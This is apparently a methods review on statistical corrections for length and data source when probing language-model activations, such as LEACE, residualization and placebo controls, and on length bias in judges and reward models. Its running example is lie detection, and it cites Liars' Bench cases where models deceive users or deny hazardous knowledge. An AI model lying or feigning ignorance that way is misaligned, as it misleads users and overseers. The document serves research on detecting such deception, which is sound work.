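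As the theory predicts, most of LEACE's loss (0.128, or 73%) came from pairs that differed in tube status. The prediction from the raw activations was 0.146, which was too high because averages that are equal on the training patients are only roughly equal on new ones. Before erasure, the linear probe detected treated pneumothoraces more easily than untreated ones. After LEACE, the treated ones were much harder to detect. TC-LEACE also beat LEACE on images without a tube, with an AUC of 0.854 against 0.808, so its advantage did not come only from keeping the tube as a shortcut.

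An eraser fitted on one group of patients and tested on another leaves some signal by chance, so the linear probe's score of 0.606 for the tube after LEACE doesn't by itself confirm the impossibility result. In a further analysis, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images that they released to the probe. After LEACE, the probe scored 0.564 among images without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After TC-LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483, which is about chance. The signal remaining after LEACE is small, but it follows the pattern that the theorem requires.

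They also tested residualization on the true tube label. Afterward, a nonlinear probe detected the tube among images with the same diagnosis better than it had from the raw activations. Its AUC rose by 0.067 for RAD-DINO, 0.066 for the general image model DINOv2 and 0.142 for BiomedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and text. Residualization moves two images with the same diagnosis further apart if only one shows a tube, much as subtracting dataset averages separated role-play lies from trivia lies in the earlier example.

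These results come from one pair of variables in one hospital's data. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so TC-LEACE estimated one of its directions from about 100 examples.

### Photographs of faces

He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, to test how the results depend on the strength of the association. The photographs are labeled for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing earrings. The researchers chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, each with one target and one covariate, and 85 pairs had enough images of every combination. The absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.684. Most of the associations were weak, and the strongest was between smiling and high cheekbones. They repeated the experiment with four image models.

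For the third of target-covariate pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of the loss in AUC on pairs of images that differed in the covariate. It made almost no difference in the middle third. In the bottom third, its AUC was lower than LEACE's by less than 0.001, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one.

The main experiment did not support one of the researchers' preset hypotheses, that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss on average over all the pairs. The average reduction was 0.0065 to 0.0071, depending on the model, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.039. After correction for the twelve planned tests, the p-values rose to between 0.056 and 0.109, above the limit of 0.05. The case for within-class erasure therefore depends on strongly associated variables, where it should help in theory and where the X-ray data also show a benefit.

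Applied to the raw activations, the formula predicted the loss for each pair of attributes with an average error of about 0.003, compared with 0.014 for a simple regression of the loss on the size of β. The formula greatly overestimated the loss for nonlinear probes, which don't depend on class averages. These probes could also still predict the covariate within target classes after LEACE, with average AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90.

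### What each choice presupposes

Global erasure is appropriate when the association between target and covariate should be removed, as when a researcher wants no linear predictor to recover source from the activations, even through its correlation with lying. Within-class erasure treats the association as part of the target. It suits a researcher who asks whether the activations represent source separately from lying, because this method leaves activations that encode only lying unchanged.

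Within-class erasure also relies on the target labels being correct. Suppose a random 10% of the labels in the lie data are wrong. The answers labelled as lies then include some honest ones, which mostly come from trivia, so x₁ covaries with source inside the labelled class. TC-LEACE would leave x₁ − 0.28x₂ instead of x₁, almost halfway to the x₁ − 0.6x₂ that LEACE leaves. Researchers who look for lying or deception often have to infer labels from a model's behaviour, so errors of this size are plausible.

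Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the choice should depend on what caused the data. They require a predictor whose output would be the same if the covariate had been different and everything it doesn't affect had not changed. Nobody can observe this directly, because each text exists in only one version. But the requirement implies a kind of statistical independence that researchers can test with ordinary data, and which kind depends on the causal diagram.

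| How the data arose | What the predictions must be independent of |
|---|---|
| The target causes the text | The covariate within each target class |
| The text causes the target, and a common cause links target and covariate | The covariate overall |
| The text causes the target, and the link comes only from how someone selected the data | The covariate within each target class |

The third row also requires that the covariate tell us nothing about the target beyond the link created by selection.

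In a film review, an example of the first row, the reviewer's rating (the target) and the film's genre (the covariate) both shape the text. If comedies get higher ratings in the data, even a predictor that uses only words expressing the reviewer's opinion will give comedies higher scores on average. Requiring equal averages across genres would penalize the predictor for reflecting a real difference in ratings. Among reviews with the same rating, however, those words are unrelated to genre.

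The second row covers votes on whether a product review is helpful, with the review's sentiment as the covariate. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the target. People who buy books may write more positive reviews and vote more generously, which links sentiment to votes. Suppose clearer reviews get more votes, and clarity is independent of sentiment and product type. A predictor that uses only clarity is then independent of sentiment overall. But votes are a collider, since both clarity and product type affect them. Among reviews with equally many votes, the less clear ones are more likely to be of books, and therefore more likely to be positive, so requiring independence within classes would penalize this predictor.

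Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT with a penalty for violating either the overall condition or the within-class condition. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that their spelling encoded an artificial covariate correlated with the rating. Ratings cause review texts, so the within-class penalty was the right one. Switching the spelling changed the predicted rating in 1.4% of reviews with that penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the overall penalty. Strong versions of the overall penalty also reduced accuracy. In another experiment, the target was the product's category and the covariate was sentiment. There, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than it was with no penalty.

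The matching penalty also helped when the association changed. Veitch and colleagues trained models on data where helpfulness and sentiment agreed in 30% of reviews, then tested them on data where they agreed in 80%. The model without a penalty did worse than chance, while models with the overall penalty, which matched this data, were much more accurate. They were slightly less accurate on data like the training set because they no longer used the association.

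If a model decides to lie before it writes the text, lying causes the text and the first row applies. This case favours TC-LEACE, which enforces a linear version of the within-class condition. If the target were instead how convincing human readers found each answer, the text would cause the target. That case would favour global erasure if a common cause linked the source to the readers' judgments.

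Both conditions concern whole groups of texts, so neither guarantees the original requirement that a predictor ignore the covariate on each text. The diagrams also link target and covariate only through common causes or selection. This leaves out a case common in deception research, where a role-play prompt may itself cause the model to lie. Changing the source would then change whether the answer is a lie, and a good lie detector should respond to that change.

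## Are length and data source nuisances or part of the signal?

Researchers often correct for length and data source because both are easy to record and often differ between the classes in a probing dataset. But either can be a consequence of the target or evidence for it.

### What models encode about length

"Length" can mean the length of the prompt, the number of tokens a model has written so far, or the number it has yet to write. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, studied the number written so far. They had models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 families shorten sentences, and trained a small neural network to predict this number from the models' activations. At the second layer's attention output, the network usually explained more than 90% of the variance. Then, while the model was writing, they multiplied the individual activations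 that best predicted the number by a constant. When the prompt specified a length, Llama-2-13B-Chat wrote shorter summaries with positive multipliers and longer ones with negative multipliers. Changing the activations that were the worst predictors made almost no difference.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model has left to write. On grade-school maths problems, always guessing the median length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reduced this to 42.3. Predicting from the prompt's length and wording alone gave about half of this improvement. While the model was writing, a probe on each token had an average error of 36.6 tokens, compared with 70.2 for a constant guess. Adding the probe's direction to the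 activations at layer 24, or subtracting it, changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to anywhere between 155 and 283.

Neither study shows that models normally use this information. Merzouk and colleagues point out that their edits show the direction can control length, but not that the unedited model uses it. They didn't test random directions, which might have had a similar effect. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network can decode information that has no function in the model. They also had to fine-tune models with a newer type of attention before their multipliers could control length.

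The results still matter when deciding whether to correct for length. An earlier example treated final length as a collider when a researcher reads the activations before the model starts writing, since the final length can't have affected them. But those activations already predict the final length, perhaps because they encode how many steps the problem requires. Regressing out the final length would remove part of that information. The correction for Di Cicco's code-correctness probe may instead have removed too little. It covered only prompt length, so the probe could still have used the expected length of the program.

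A length direction from one dataset may also fail on another. Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe on answers in which Llama counted down to zero, and it predicted the remaining length to within about 4 tokens. When Llama counted up, the same probe was off by 184 tokens, compared with 118 for guessing the median. Across three models, probes trained on counting tasks beat the median guess on a different dataset in 2 of 28 tests, and probes trained on ordinary language did so in 29 of 44. A researcher who fits a length direction on trivia answers and projects it out of role-play answers may therefore leave length in place and remove something else.

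Length is also only partially disentangled from content, according to Moon and colleagues. In one of their examples, the unedited model summarised a news item in 7 words, saying that an Armenian midfielder might miss a match. With a multiplier of −10, the edited model used 19 words and added the player's name and who had told reporters.

### Projecting length out of a probe

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) studied how models judge sources. Their prompts were workplace chats in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a quantity such as customer retention. One source described either a suitable statistical method or an unsuitable one full of technical jargon. Pradhan and Goley trained a mass-mean probe on OLMo 3.1 32B's activations to tell the two kinds of method apart. When they trained it on one of three domains (venture capital, marketing and public health)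 and tested it on another, the AUC averaged 0.92 over the six combinations.

Prompts with unsuitable methods were shorter in all three domains, so Pradhan and Goley fitted a regression that predicts prompt length from the activations, projected its direction out of them, and retrained the probe. The average AUC fell to 0.79. They conclude that the activations contain substantial information about the method beyond prompt length. The AUC is still far enough above chance to support this, at least for the length information that a single direction can capture.

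The 0.13 drop is harder to interpret. The probe may have relied on length, in which case the original score was too high. But method and length were correlated in these prompts, so a regression that predicts length could also have given weight to features that encode the method. Projecting out the fitted direction would then have removed part of the target. Attributing the whole drop to one of these effects would require assuming that the other didn't occur.

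Among the individual pairs of domains, length alone distinguished the two kinds of method well in marketing (AUC 0.85) and public health (0.94), but not in venture capital (0.49), where the average prompt lengths were nearly equal (379 and 384 tokens).

| Training domain | Test domain | AUC before | AUC after projecting out length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Marketing | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Venture capital | Public health | 0.93 | 0.72 |
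| Marketing | Venture capital | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Marketing | Public health | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Public health | Venture capital | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Public health | Marketing | 0.98 | 0.79 |

We would expect the improvement in the third row if the probe had learned to use length in marketing, where it helps, and then applied it to venture capital, where it doesn't. The first two rows are more surprising, because projecting out length lowered AUC by 0.18 and 0.21 even though those probes were trained on venture capital and had little opportunity to learn a length cue. The fifth row also shows a loss, although length was useless in the test domain. These three results suggest that the projection removed some information about the method.

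Pradhan and Goley also removed jargon density, the share of words in the source's message that were on a list of 39 technical terms. The unsuitable methods contained more of these terms in venture capital and marketing but fewer in public health. On the same prompts, this correction raised the average AUC from 0.83 to 0.93 for Qwen 32B but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.89 for OLMo. OLMo's transfer from venture capital to public health fell from 0.93 to 0.71. Losing a useful density cue can't easily explain this drop, because a probe that relied on density would have ranked the public health prompts backwards. Here too, the correction probably removed some of the target.

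### Three measures, three rankings

When the target makes texts longer, the predictor that looks best can depend on the choice of measure. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) tested whether sentence embeddings encode how many propositions, or minimal units of meaning, a sentence contains. Human annotators had counted the propositions in sentences from Wikipedia. A sentence with more propositions usually needs more words, so token count alone predicts the number of propositions well.

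Li and colleagues used three measures on 539 test sentences. The first was the rank correlation between the prediction and the human count. The second was the same correlation after they regressed token count out of both. The third was the predictor's accuracy at ranking 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions, where chance is 50%.

| Predictor | Raw correlation | Correlation after removing length | Accuracy on equal-length pairs |
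|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on MiniLM embeddings | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | Not defined |
| Probe on Qwen3 4B embeddings | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| Probe on Qwen3 0.6B embeddings | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Idea-density rules (CPIDR) | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Predicate count | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |

By raw correlation, token count beats two of the three probes. With length removed, token count has no signal left, and MiniLM ranks first, ahead of the two Qwen3 probes. On equal-length pairs, the larger Qwen3 probe overtakes MiniLM, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the reversal may be due to chance. The pairs also give more weight to common sentence lengths, because twenty sentences of the same length can form up to 190 pairs, while two can form only one.

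Li and colleagues write that raw correlation "would have lied". This is right if the claim is that embeddings contain information about propositions that length does not provide. But for someone who only wants to estimate the number of propositions, length is legitimate evidence, because the propositions are often the reason a sentence is long. Token count agreed with the reference annotation better than the human annotators agreed with each other (0.810 against 0.735). It was least useful for long sentences, where an estimate would help most. Among sentences of at least 36 tokens, its correlation fell to 0.456, while the MiniLM probe still reached 0.724.

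### Is a longer answer better or just longer?

Developers often compare language models by asking a person or another model which of two answers is better. Longer answers tend to win. Some of them are padded, and others contain more information.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a prompt can easily change the win rate. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, has a win rate of 50% against itself. The rate rose to 64.3% when they asked the model for as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

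To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = logistic(θ + φ tanh(Δ / s) + ψγ)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows the model's advantage to vary with the difficulty of the instruction, γ. After fitting the regression, they set Δ to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates the win rate if both models wrote answers of the same length.

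Dubois and colleagues explicitly treat length as a mediator between the model and the judge's preference, and they want to estimate only the direct effect. Any common cause of length and preference would bias that estimate, and the completeness of an answer is one such cause. Suppose a judge cares only about how many facts an answer contains, and every fact takes 20 tokens. Length would predict the judge's preferences perfectly even though the judge has no length bias. A model that always supplied more facts would lose its entire advantage when the regression set the length difference to zero.

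A developer could raise a model's corrected win rate by cutting short its answers to the questions it handles worst, because the regression would then attribute those defeats to length. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues penalised large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model before it attributes any to length.

The correction reduced the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. For an older version of GPT-4, the range shifted from 9.4–23.2% to 21.6–33.8%, which is only 1.6 percentage points narrower. The remaining gap could be length bias that the regression missed, or the concise answers could really be worse.

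The best evidence for the correction comes from human votes, which are separate from the regression. Across 38 models, the correction raised the score's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). This suggests that the correction removed more bias than useful information, at least for ranking models. It doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length effects, since human voters may also favour long answers.

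*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. To vary them, the paper used different prompts, including one that asked for a verbose answer full of trivial and unrelated details and one that asked for a deep treatment of the question's core issues. Both prompts can produce long answers, so a researcher can't tell from token count alone which kind the judge is rewarding.

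### Reward models that overcorrect

A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models. If the reward model favours long answers, the language model learns to write more than it needs to. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models still had this bias. Each grade-school maths problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the longer version.

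All five reward models showed a length bias, but not in the same direction. The oldest rewarded verbosity. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, penalised verbosity and could score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and harm performance.

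The algebra of residualization suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each fact and ignores padding. An answer's length is 20 tokens per fact plus some padding. The number of facts has a standard deviation of 1, and padding varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 tokens. Regressing the reward on length gives a slope of 20 / (400 + 400) = 0.025 points per token. Subtracting this slope leaves

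facts − 0.025 × (20 × facts + padding) = 0.5 × facts − 0.025 × padding

The corrected reward has no correlation with length. But each fact now adds only half a point, and 40 tokens of padding lowers the reward as much as leaving out two facts. The original reward had no length bias, and the correction created one against longer responses.

Fein and colleagues avoid much of this problem in their own correction by holding correctness fixed. They use mean projection with verbose correct answers as one class and concise correct answers to the same questions as the other, so the direction between the class averages should contain little information about correctness. In Pradhan and Goley's prompts, by contrast, length and target varied together. Fein and colleagues' projection narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. It may remove padding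 more than length as such, since the long versions were rewrites of the short ones and needed no new content. Fein and colleagues aim only to stop verbosity from making a wrong answer beat a right one, not to make the reward unrelated to length in general.

According to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), earlier corrections either assumed that the relation between length and reward was linear or left its form unspecified. The paper instead trains a small model to fit the curve and reports better results on several benchmarks. A better fit corrects the bias more accurately if length is purely a nuisance, but if good answers are longer because they contain more, the correction also removes more of the reward for their quality.

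*CoLD* (2025) tries to limit this risk for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. It combines a fixed length penalty with a learned estimate of the reward that comes from verbose style. The method adds noise to the estimator's input features to make it less likely to learn the reasoning itself. The noise makes subtle content harder to use, but it doesn't distinguish redundant extra steps in a proof from necessary ones.

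### What a source label stands for

A source label usually stands for many variables. Texts from the same dataset may share a topic, a prompt template and a set of annotators. Texts by one author share a style and often opinions, and measurements from one recording session share equipment and conditions. A researcher who regresses out source removes all of these, although some may be part of the target. In the invented lie data, the role-play lies follow instructions to play a character, while the trivia lies may be spontaneous, in which case the source label partly reflects the kind of lie.

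Sources also differ in their share of positive cases, and whether to correct for this depends on the cause. If a curator chose to make 80% of the role-play answers lies, that figure is not evidence about role-play in general, and the researcher can rebalance the data without losing anything useful. But if role-play itself makes the model lie more often, a good lie detector should respond to role-play, as discussed in the previous section.

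### The cost of identical representations

Some researchers try to make a classifier work on several sources by training representations that have the same distribution in all of them. This approach is common in domain adaptation, where a researcher has labels for one source and wants good predictions on another. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that if the two sources differ in their share of positive cases, no method of this kind can reduce the combined error on them below a certain minimum. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) explains that this minimum rises as the two sources' representations become more alike.

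As calculated earlier, a detector that uses such representations must flag the same share of answers in both sources of the lie data, so its error rate averages at least 30%. Domain adaptation can divide these errors very unevenly between the sources. A researcher who has labels only for the role-play answers might train a detector that makes no mistakes on them. It would flag 80% of the role-play answers, so it would also have to flag 80% of the trivia answers. Only 20% of the trivia answers are lies, so at least 60% of them would get the wrong label.

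We can also work out how much information about source a good detector needs. Let a be the highest accuracy with which any classifier can identify the source from the representation, when the two sources are equally large. The shares that a lie detector flags in the two sources can then differ by at most 2a − 1. The true shares differ by 0.6, so the average error is at least

(0.6 − (2a − 1)) / 2 = 0.8 − a

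Anyone who knows which answers are lies can guess their source with 80% accuracy, so a representation that allows perfect lie detection must reveal the source at least that well. If the representation reveals nothing about source, guesses about source are 50% accurate and the lie detector's error is at least 30%. If those guesses are 65% accurate, the minimum error is 15%.

This limit disappears if the researcher rebalances the sources so that lies are equally common in both. The 2020 paper develops another solution, which is to match the distributions within each class instead of overall. This is the nonlinear counterpart of within-class erasure, and it requires labels, or at least good estimates of the class shares, for both sources.

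### Batch correction

Genomics researchers have a similar problem. Laboratories process tissue samples in batches, and differences in chemicals or equipment shift the measurements for a whole batch. Suppose one batch contains samples from 40 patients and 10 healthy people, and another contains samples from 10 patients and 40 healthy people. The lie data has the same proportions, so subtracting each batch's average would shrink a real difference between patients and healthy people by 36%.

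Subtracting a within-class slope, as described in the section on regression, avoids this shrinkage on average. But the estimated batch effect contains random error, and the subtraction applies the same error to all 50 samples in a batch. Because 40 of those samples come from patients, the error also shifts the patients' average relative to the healthy group's.

An ordinary significance test on the corrected data doesn't account for this shared error, because it leaves out which batch each of the 100 samples came from. Its standard error is too small by a factor of √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between batch and disease. Here r is 0.6, so the factor is 0.8, and a gene unrelated to the disease will pass a 5% significance threshold about 12% of the time. Among 20,000 such genes, that means about 2,300 false findings instead of 1,000. If the batches were split 45 to 5, the false positive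 rate would be 24%. The problem doesn't arise in a balanced design, where r is zero. Researchers with an unbalanced design can avoid it by including batch in the final regression instead of correcting the data beforehand.

The same error can create a false probe result. Suppose the 2,560 numbers in each activation are pure noise. A researcher uses the 1,000 answers in the lie data to estimate a within-class source slope for each number, corrects the activations with these slopes, and trains a mass-mean probe on the result. If the researcher corrects new answers with the same slopes, the probe will identify lies among them with about 73% accuracy. The true slopes are all zero, but each estimate has some random error, so the correction shifts every role-play answer by the same 2,560 errors. The probe's weights partly align with these shifts, so it can detect role-play, which predicts lying.

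Fitting the correction only on the training data does not prevent this, because the calculation already fits it that way. The pooled slope prevents it, but with the 36% loss. TC-LEACE, which doesn't use a new answer's source label, also prevents it.

### Within and across datasets

*Beyond Liars' Bench* suggests that source is more than a nuisance that shifts the average activation, so correcting for that shift may not be enough to let a lie probe transfer from one dataset to another. After each of a model's answers, the researchers added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the reply "No", and trained logistic probes on the activation at the final token. They trained one probe on separate data. For comparison, they also trained a new probe on half of each test dataset and tested it on the other half. The table gives the AUCs for probes about two-thirds of the way through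 Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

| Test dataset | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false in a game | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The scores in the right-hand column don't establish that the probes detect lying. Each probe may rely on something that accompanies lies only in its own dataset, as can happen under perfect aliasing. The left-hand column doesn't show that the activations lack a lie signal either, because an AUC of 0.12 means the probe separated the classes well but ranked them backwards.

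Subtracting each test dataset's average activation can't fix this failure, because the AUC compares answers only with others from the same dataset, and the subtraction changes all their scores by the same amount. The probe must fail because the direction that separates lies from honest answers differs between the training data and the test data. Removing source averages from a mixed training set might change the probe's direction, but it wouldn't make different kinds of lies share a direction.

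A model may represent a false denial under safety pressure differently from an invented fact. The dataset name would then indicate the kind of lie, and a correction that forced one direction to work on every dataset would discard part of the signal. *Beyond Liars' Bench* recommends future work on separate probes for different kinds of context, with another component that chooses between them. Such a detector would use information about the data source instead of removing it.

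## How can a researcher check whether a correction removed real signal?

A probe's score can fall after a correction for several reasons, so researchers need tests where they know in advance what a good correction would do. They can invent signals and labels, evaluate the probe without changing the activations, or change the texts.

### Before correcting

The researcher should write down the question and the causal graph before seeing any corrected results. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick the graph that preserves the finding they prefer. They should then measure how well each covariate predicts the target by itself.

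A significance test is a poor substitute for that measurement. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) treats question length as an unlikely explanation for its probe's accuracy, partly because lengths did not differ significantly between its categories (p = 0.053). But a p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the strength of the association. With two categories, p = 0.053 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 for 100 questions and about 0.02 for 10,000. The paper's comparison with simple text classifiers is more informative, because those classifiers were substantially less accurate than the probe, which reached 90%.

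A researcher can also use the association to estimate the expected loss. At a correlation of 0.6, pooled residualization should remove 36% of the class gap from an activation that encodes only the target, and the formula by He and colleagues predicts the loss in AUC from global erasure. A much larger loss suggests that the activation also encodes the covariate. A loss of the expected size is consistent with an activation that encodes only lying or only length.

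No calculation of this kind can show whether the covariate is part of the target. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, simulated a score that mixed true quality with a surface feature. When the two were unrelated, regressing out the surface feature raised the score's AUC for quality from 0.783 to 0.951. When they correlated at 0.8, the same correction lowered it from 0.933 to 0.737. Weon and Kang had set thresholds that a score must meet before anyone corrects it, including one for the share of its variance that surface features explain. The correction still damaged some simulated scores that met every threshold.

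### Planting a signal

A researcher can run a positive control, which is a test that should succeed if the method works. They add an artificial signal to the activations and measure how much of it survives the correction.

In the lie data, the researcher could randomly choose 400 role-play answers and 100 trivia answers, give them an artificial label of 1, and label the rest 0. This label correlates with source at 0.6. The researcher then adds 1 unit along a random direction to every activation with label 1. Subtracting the dataset averages should shrink the planted gap from 1 to 0.64, as it did for lying in the earlier example. To separate the planted signal from anything already in the activations, the researcher can run the correction with and without the planted signal and take the difference.

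For simple residualization, the algebra already gives this result, so a different number means a programming error. The test is more useful for INLP, nonlinear erasers, or a correction for several covariates at once, where the loss is hard to calculate. The researcher should repeat the whole procedure each time, including any cross-validation.

A planted signal is simpler than a real one, because it lies along a single direction and has the same strength in every text. LEACE would delete all of a signal planted along the difference between the source averages, but much of a signal planted along a random direction could survive. Testing both directions gives a range for how much of the real signal might survive.

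Researchers can also create a correlation by choosing which examples to include. Weon and Kang did this with three language models that judged computer code. The judges scored correct code higher than buggy code whether or not it had comments. Weon and Kang then chose samples in which correct solutions increasingly had comments and buggy ones did not. The judges' raw performance did not change much, but regressing out format made their scores rank correct code above buggy code less often. When the correlation was perfect, this rate fell by 0.27 to 0.33. Format also appeared to explain as much as 71% of the variance in a judge's scores, compared with 0% in the balanced sample.

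Braun proposes planting a signal when testing whether a model has memorised benchmark questions. The researcher trains a model on the questions a known number of times and finds the fewest exposures that the probe can detect. If the probe needs many exposures, Braun recommends reporting that detection limit as the result.

*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) recommends running the complete analysis on artificial data made from each variable in the experiment, on other measurements such as reaction times, and on random data. In one of its examples, each of four brain-scanning runs contains one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two. Suppose the brain signal is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, whatever the condition. Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference.

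Cross-validation gives a different result. When the researcher holds out a run where A came first, A comes second in two of the three remaining runs. A averages 16.7 in the training data and B 13.3, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. This happens in every run, so accuracy is 0%. An ordinary t-test on reaction times would miss this problem, but running the same cross-validated analysis on them would reveal it. Small crossed datasets of lies could have the same problem.

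*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* used this approach to compare regression with rebalancing the data as ways to correct for sex and recruitment site. For each method, the researchers tested how well brain scans predicted misuse, sex and site, and how well sex and site each predicted misuse.

### A placebo covariate

A placebo covariate is a variable that can't matter but has the same correlation with the target as the real covariate. In the lie data, the researcher could assign a label of 1 to a random 80% of the lies and a random 20% of the honest answers. The model has no information about this label except through lying or something that accompanies it. The researcher then corrects for the placebo in the same way as for source and compares the losses.

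| What the activation encodes | Class gap left after residualizing on source | Class gap left after residualizing on the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Lying only | 64% | 64% |
| Length only | 64% | 64% |
| Source only | 0% | 64% |
| Lying and source equally | 40% | 64% |

The placebo removes 36% of the gap in every row, which is the loss the correlation alone would cause. If regressing out source removes more than that, the activation encodes source beyond its link with lying. The first two rows are identical, so this test can't distinguish lying from length either.

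A random placebo label doesn't work for global concept erasure. Its two classes differ only in their proportions of lies, so the difference between their average activations points along the difference between lies and honest answers. LEACE would remove that whole direction, even if the placebo correlated only weakly with lying. A fairer placebo needs its own direction. Before erasing the placebo label, the researcher could add it to the activations along a random direction, about as strongly as the model encodes source.

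Researchers can also check real attributes that an edit should leave intact. *MANCE* (2026) evaluates erasure on the CelebA photographs by measuring its effect on the five attributes least correlated with the erased one and the five most correlated with it. The most correlated attributes are the harder test, because an eraser that removes gender, for example, has to keep attributes that often accompany it. An eraser that does nothing would pass both tests, so researchers also have to confirm that it removed the intended attribute.

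### A classifier that never used the covariate

Kumar and colleagues recommend testing a removal method on a "clean" classifier, one that doesn't use the covariate. If the covariate is the source of the answers, the researcher can train a lie classifier only on role-play answers. Source doesn't vary in this training data, so it can't help the classifier detect lies there. The researcher then freezes the classifier, applies the correction and checks whether the classifier's predictions change.

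The classifier is clean only with respect to source, since it may still rely on length or on features specific to role-play lies. A global eraser will usually fail this test when lying and source are correlated. A clean classifier gives role-play answers higher scores on average because more of them are lies, and linear guardedness rules out that difference. A failure may therefore come from removing the whole association rather than from a coding error.

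Kumar and colleagues also propose a spuriousness score to measure how much a classifier depends on a covariate. It uses only the minority group, the examples that go against the association. In the lie data, these are the 100 trivia lies and the 100 honest role-play answers. For a classifier f, the score is

ψ(f) = |1 − (minority accuracy of f) / (minority accuracy of a clean classifier)|

A classifier that predicts from source alone gets every minority example wrong, so it scores 1, while a clean classifier scores 0. In synthetic text, Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between this score and how much a classifier's prediction changed when they edited the covariate in the sentence.

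The score can miss overcorrection, though. Suppose the activations encode only lying and the researcher subtracts the dataset averages. As calculated earlier, trivia lies move to 0.8 and honest role-play answers to −0.8, so the two groups become easier to separate.

| Answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Minority group (200) | 92% | 99% |
| Majority group (800) | 92% | 71% |
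| All | 92% | 77% |

After the correction, the spuriousness score is only |1 − 0.99 / 0.92| ≈ 0.08, although overall accuracy has dropped by 15 points. A researcher who reported results only for the minority group would make the damage look like an improvement.

Weon and Kang found this pattern in real data. They regressed surface features, such as the number of words shared with the question, out of a model's scores for how well sentences answered questions. The AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.882 among sentences where a predictor based on surface features was wrong, but fell from 0.932 to 0.836 over all sentences. In a simulation where the score didn't depend on the surface feature, the AUC on such a subset still rose from 0.903 to 0.987, while the overall AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.748. Weon and Kang therefore require researchers to report the gain on the subset together with the overall loss.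 Under their protocol, researchers can also leave the data uncorrected, which was recommended for six of their twelve sets of results.

### Why a probe at chance may prove nothing

After using LEACE, a researcher may train a linear probe for the covariate and report that it performs at chance. LEACE guarantees this result on the data used to fit it, because linear guardedness means that no linear predictor has a lower loss than a constant. Logistic regression minimizes its loss, so a fully converged probe gives every text the same score, and its AUC is exactly 0.5. This would happen even if LEACE had also deleted the target, or if a nonlinear probe could still predict the covariate perfectly.

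Testing the probe on new texts provides some evidence, because the averages there are only approximately equal. He and colleagues show that the squared size of the remaining difference grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples. With 2,560 dimensions and 1,000 answers, that difference could be large. But a linear probe that performs at chance on new texts doesn't rule out nonlinear information or differences within classes, such as those that LEACE left in the two-dimensional example.

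A researcher should use a nonlinear probe as well as the linear one. In one of Weon and Kang's tests, residualization brought the linear probe's score for recovering the surface information close to chance but raised a nonlinear probe's score from 0.581 to 0.827.

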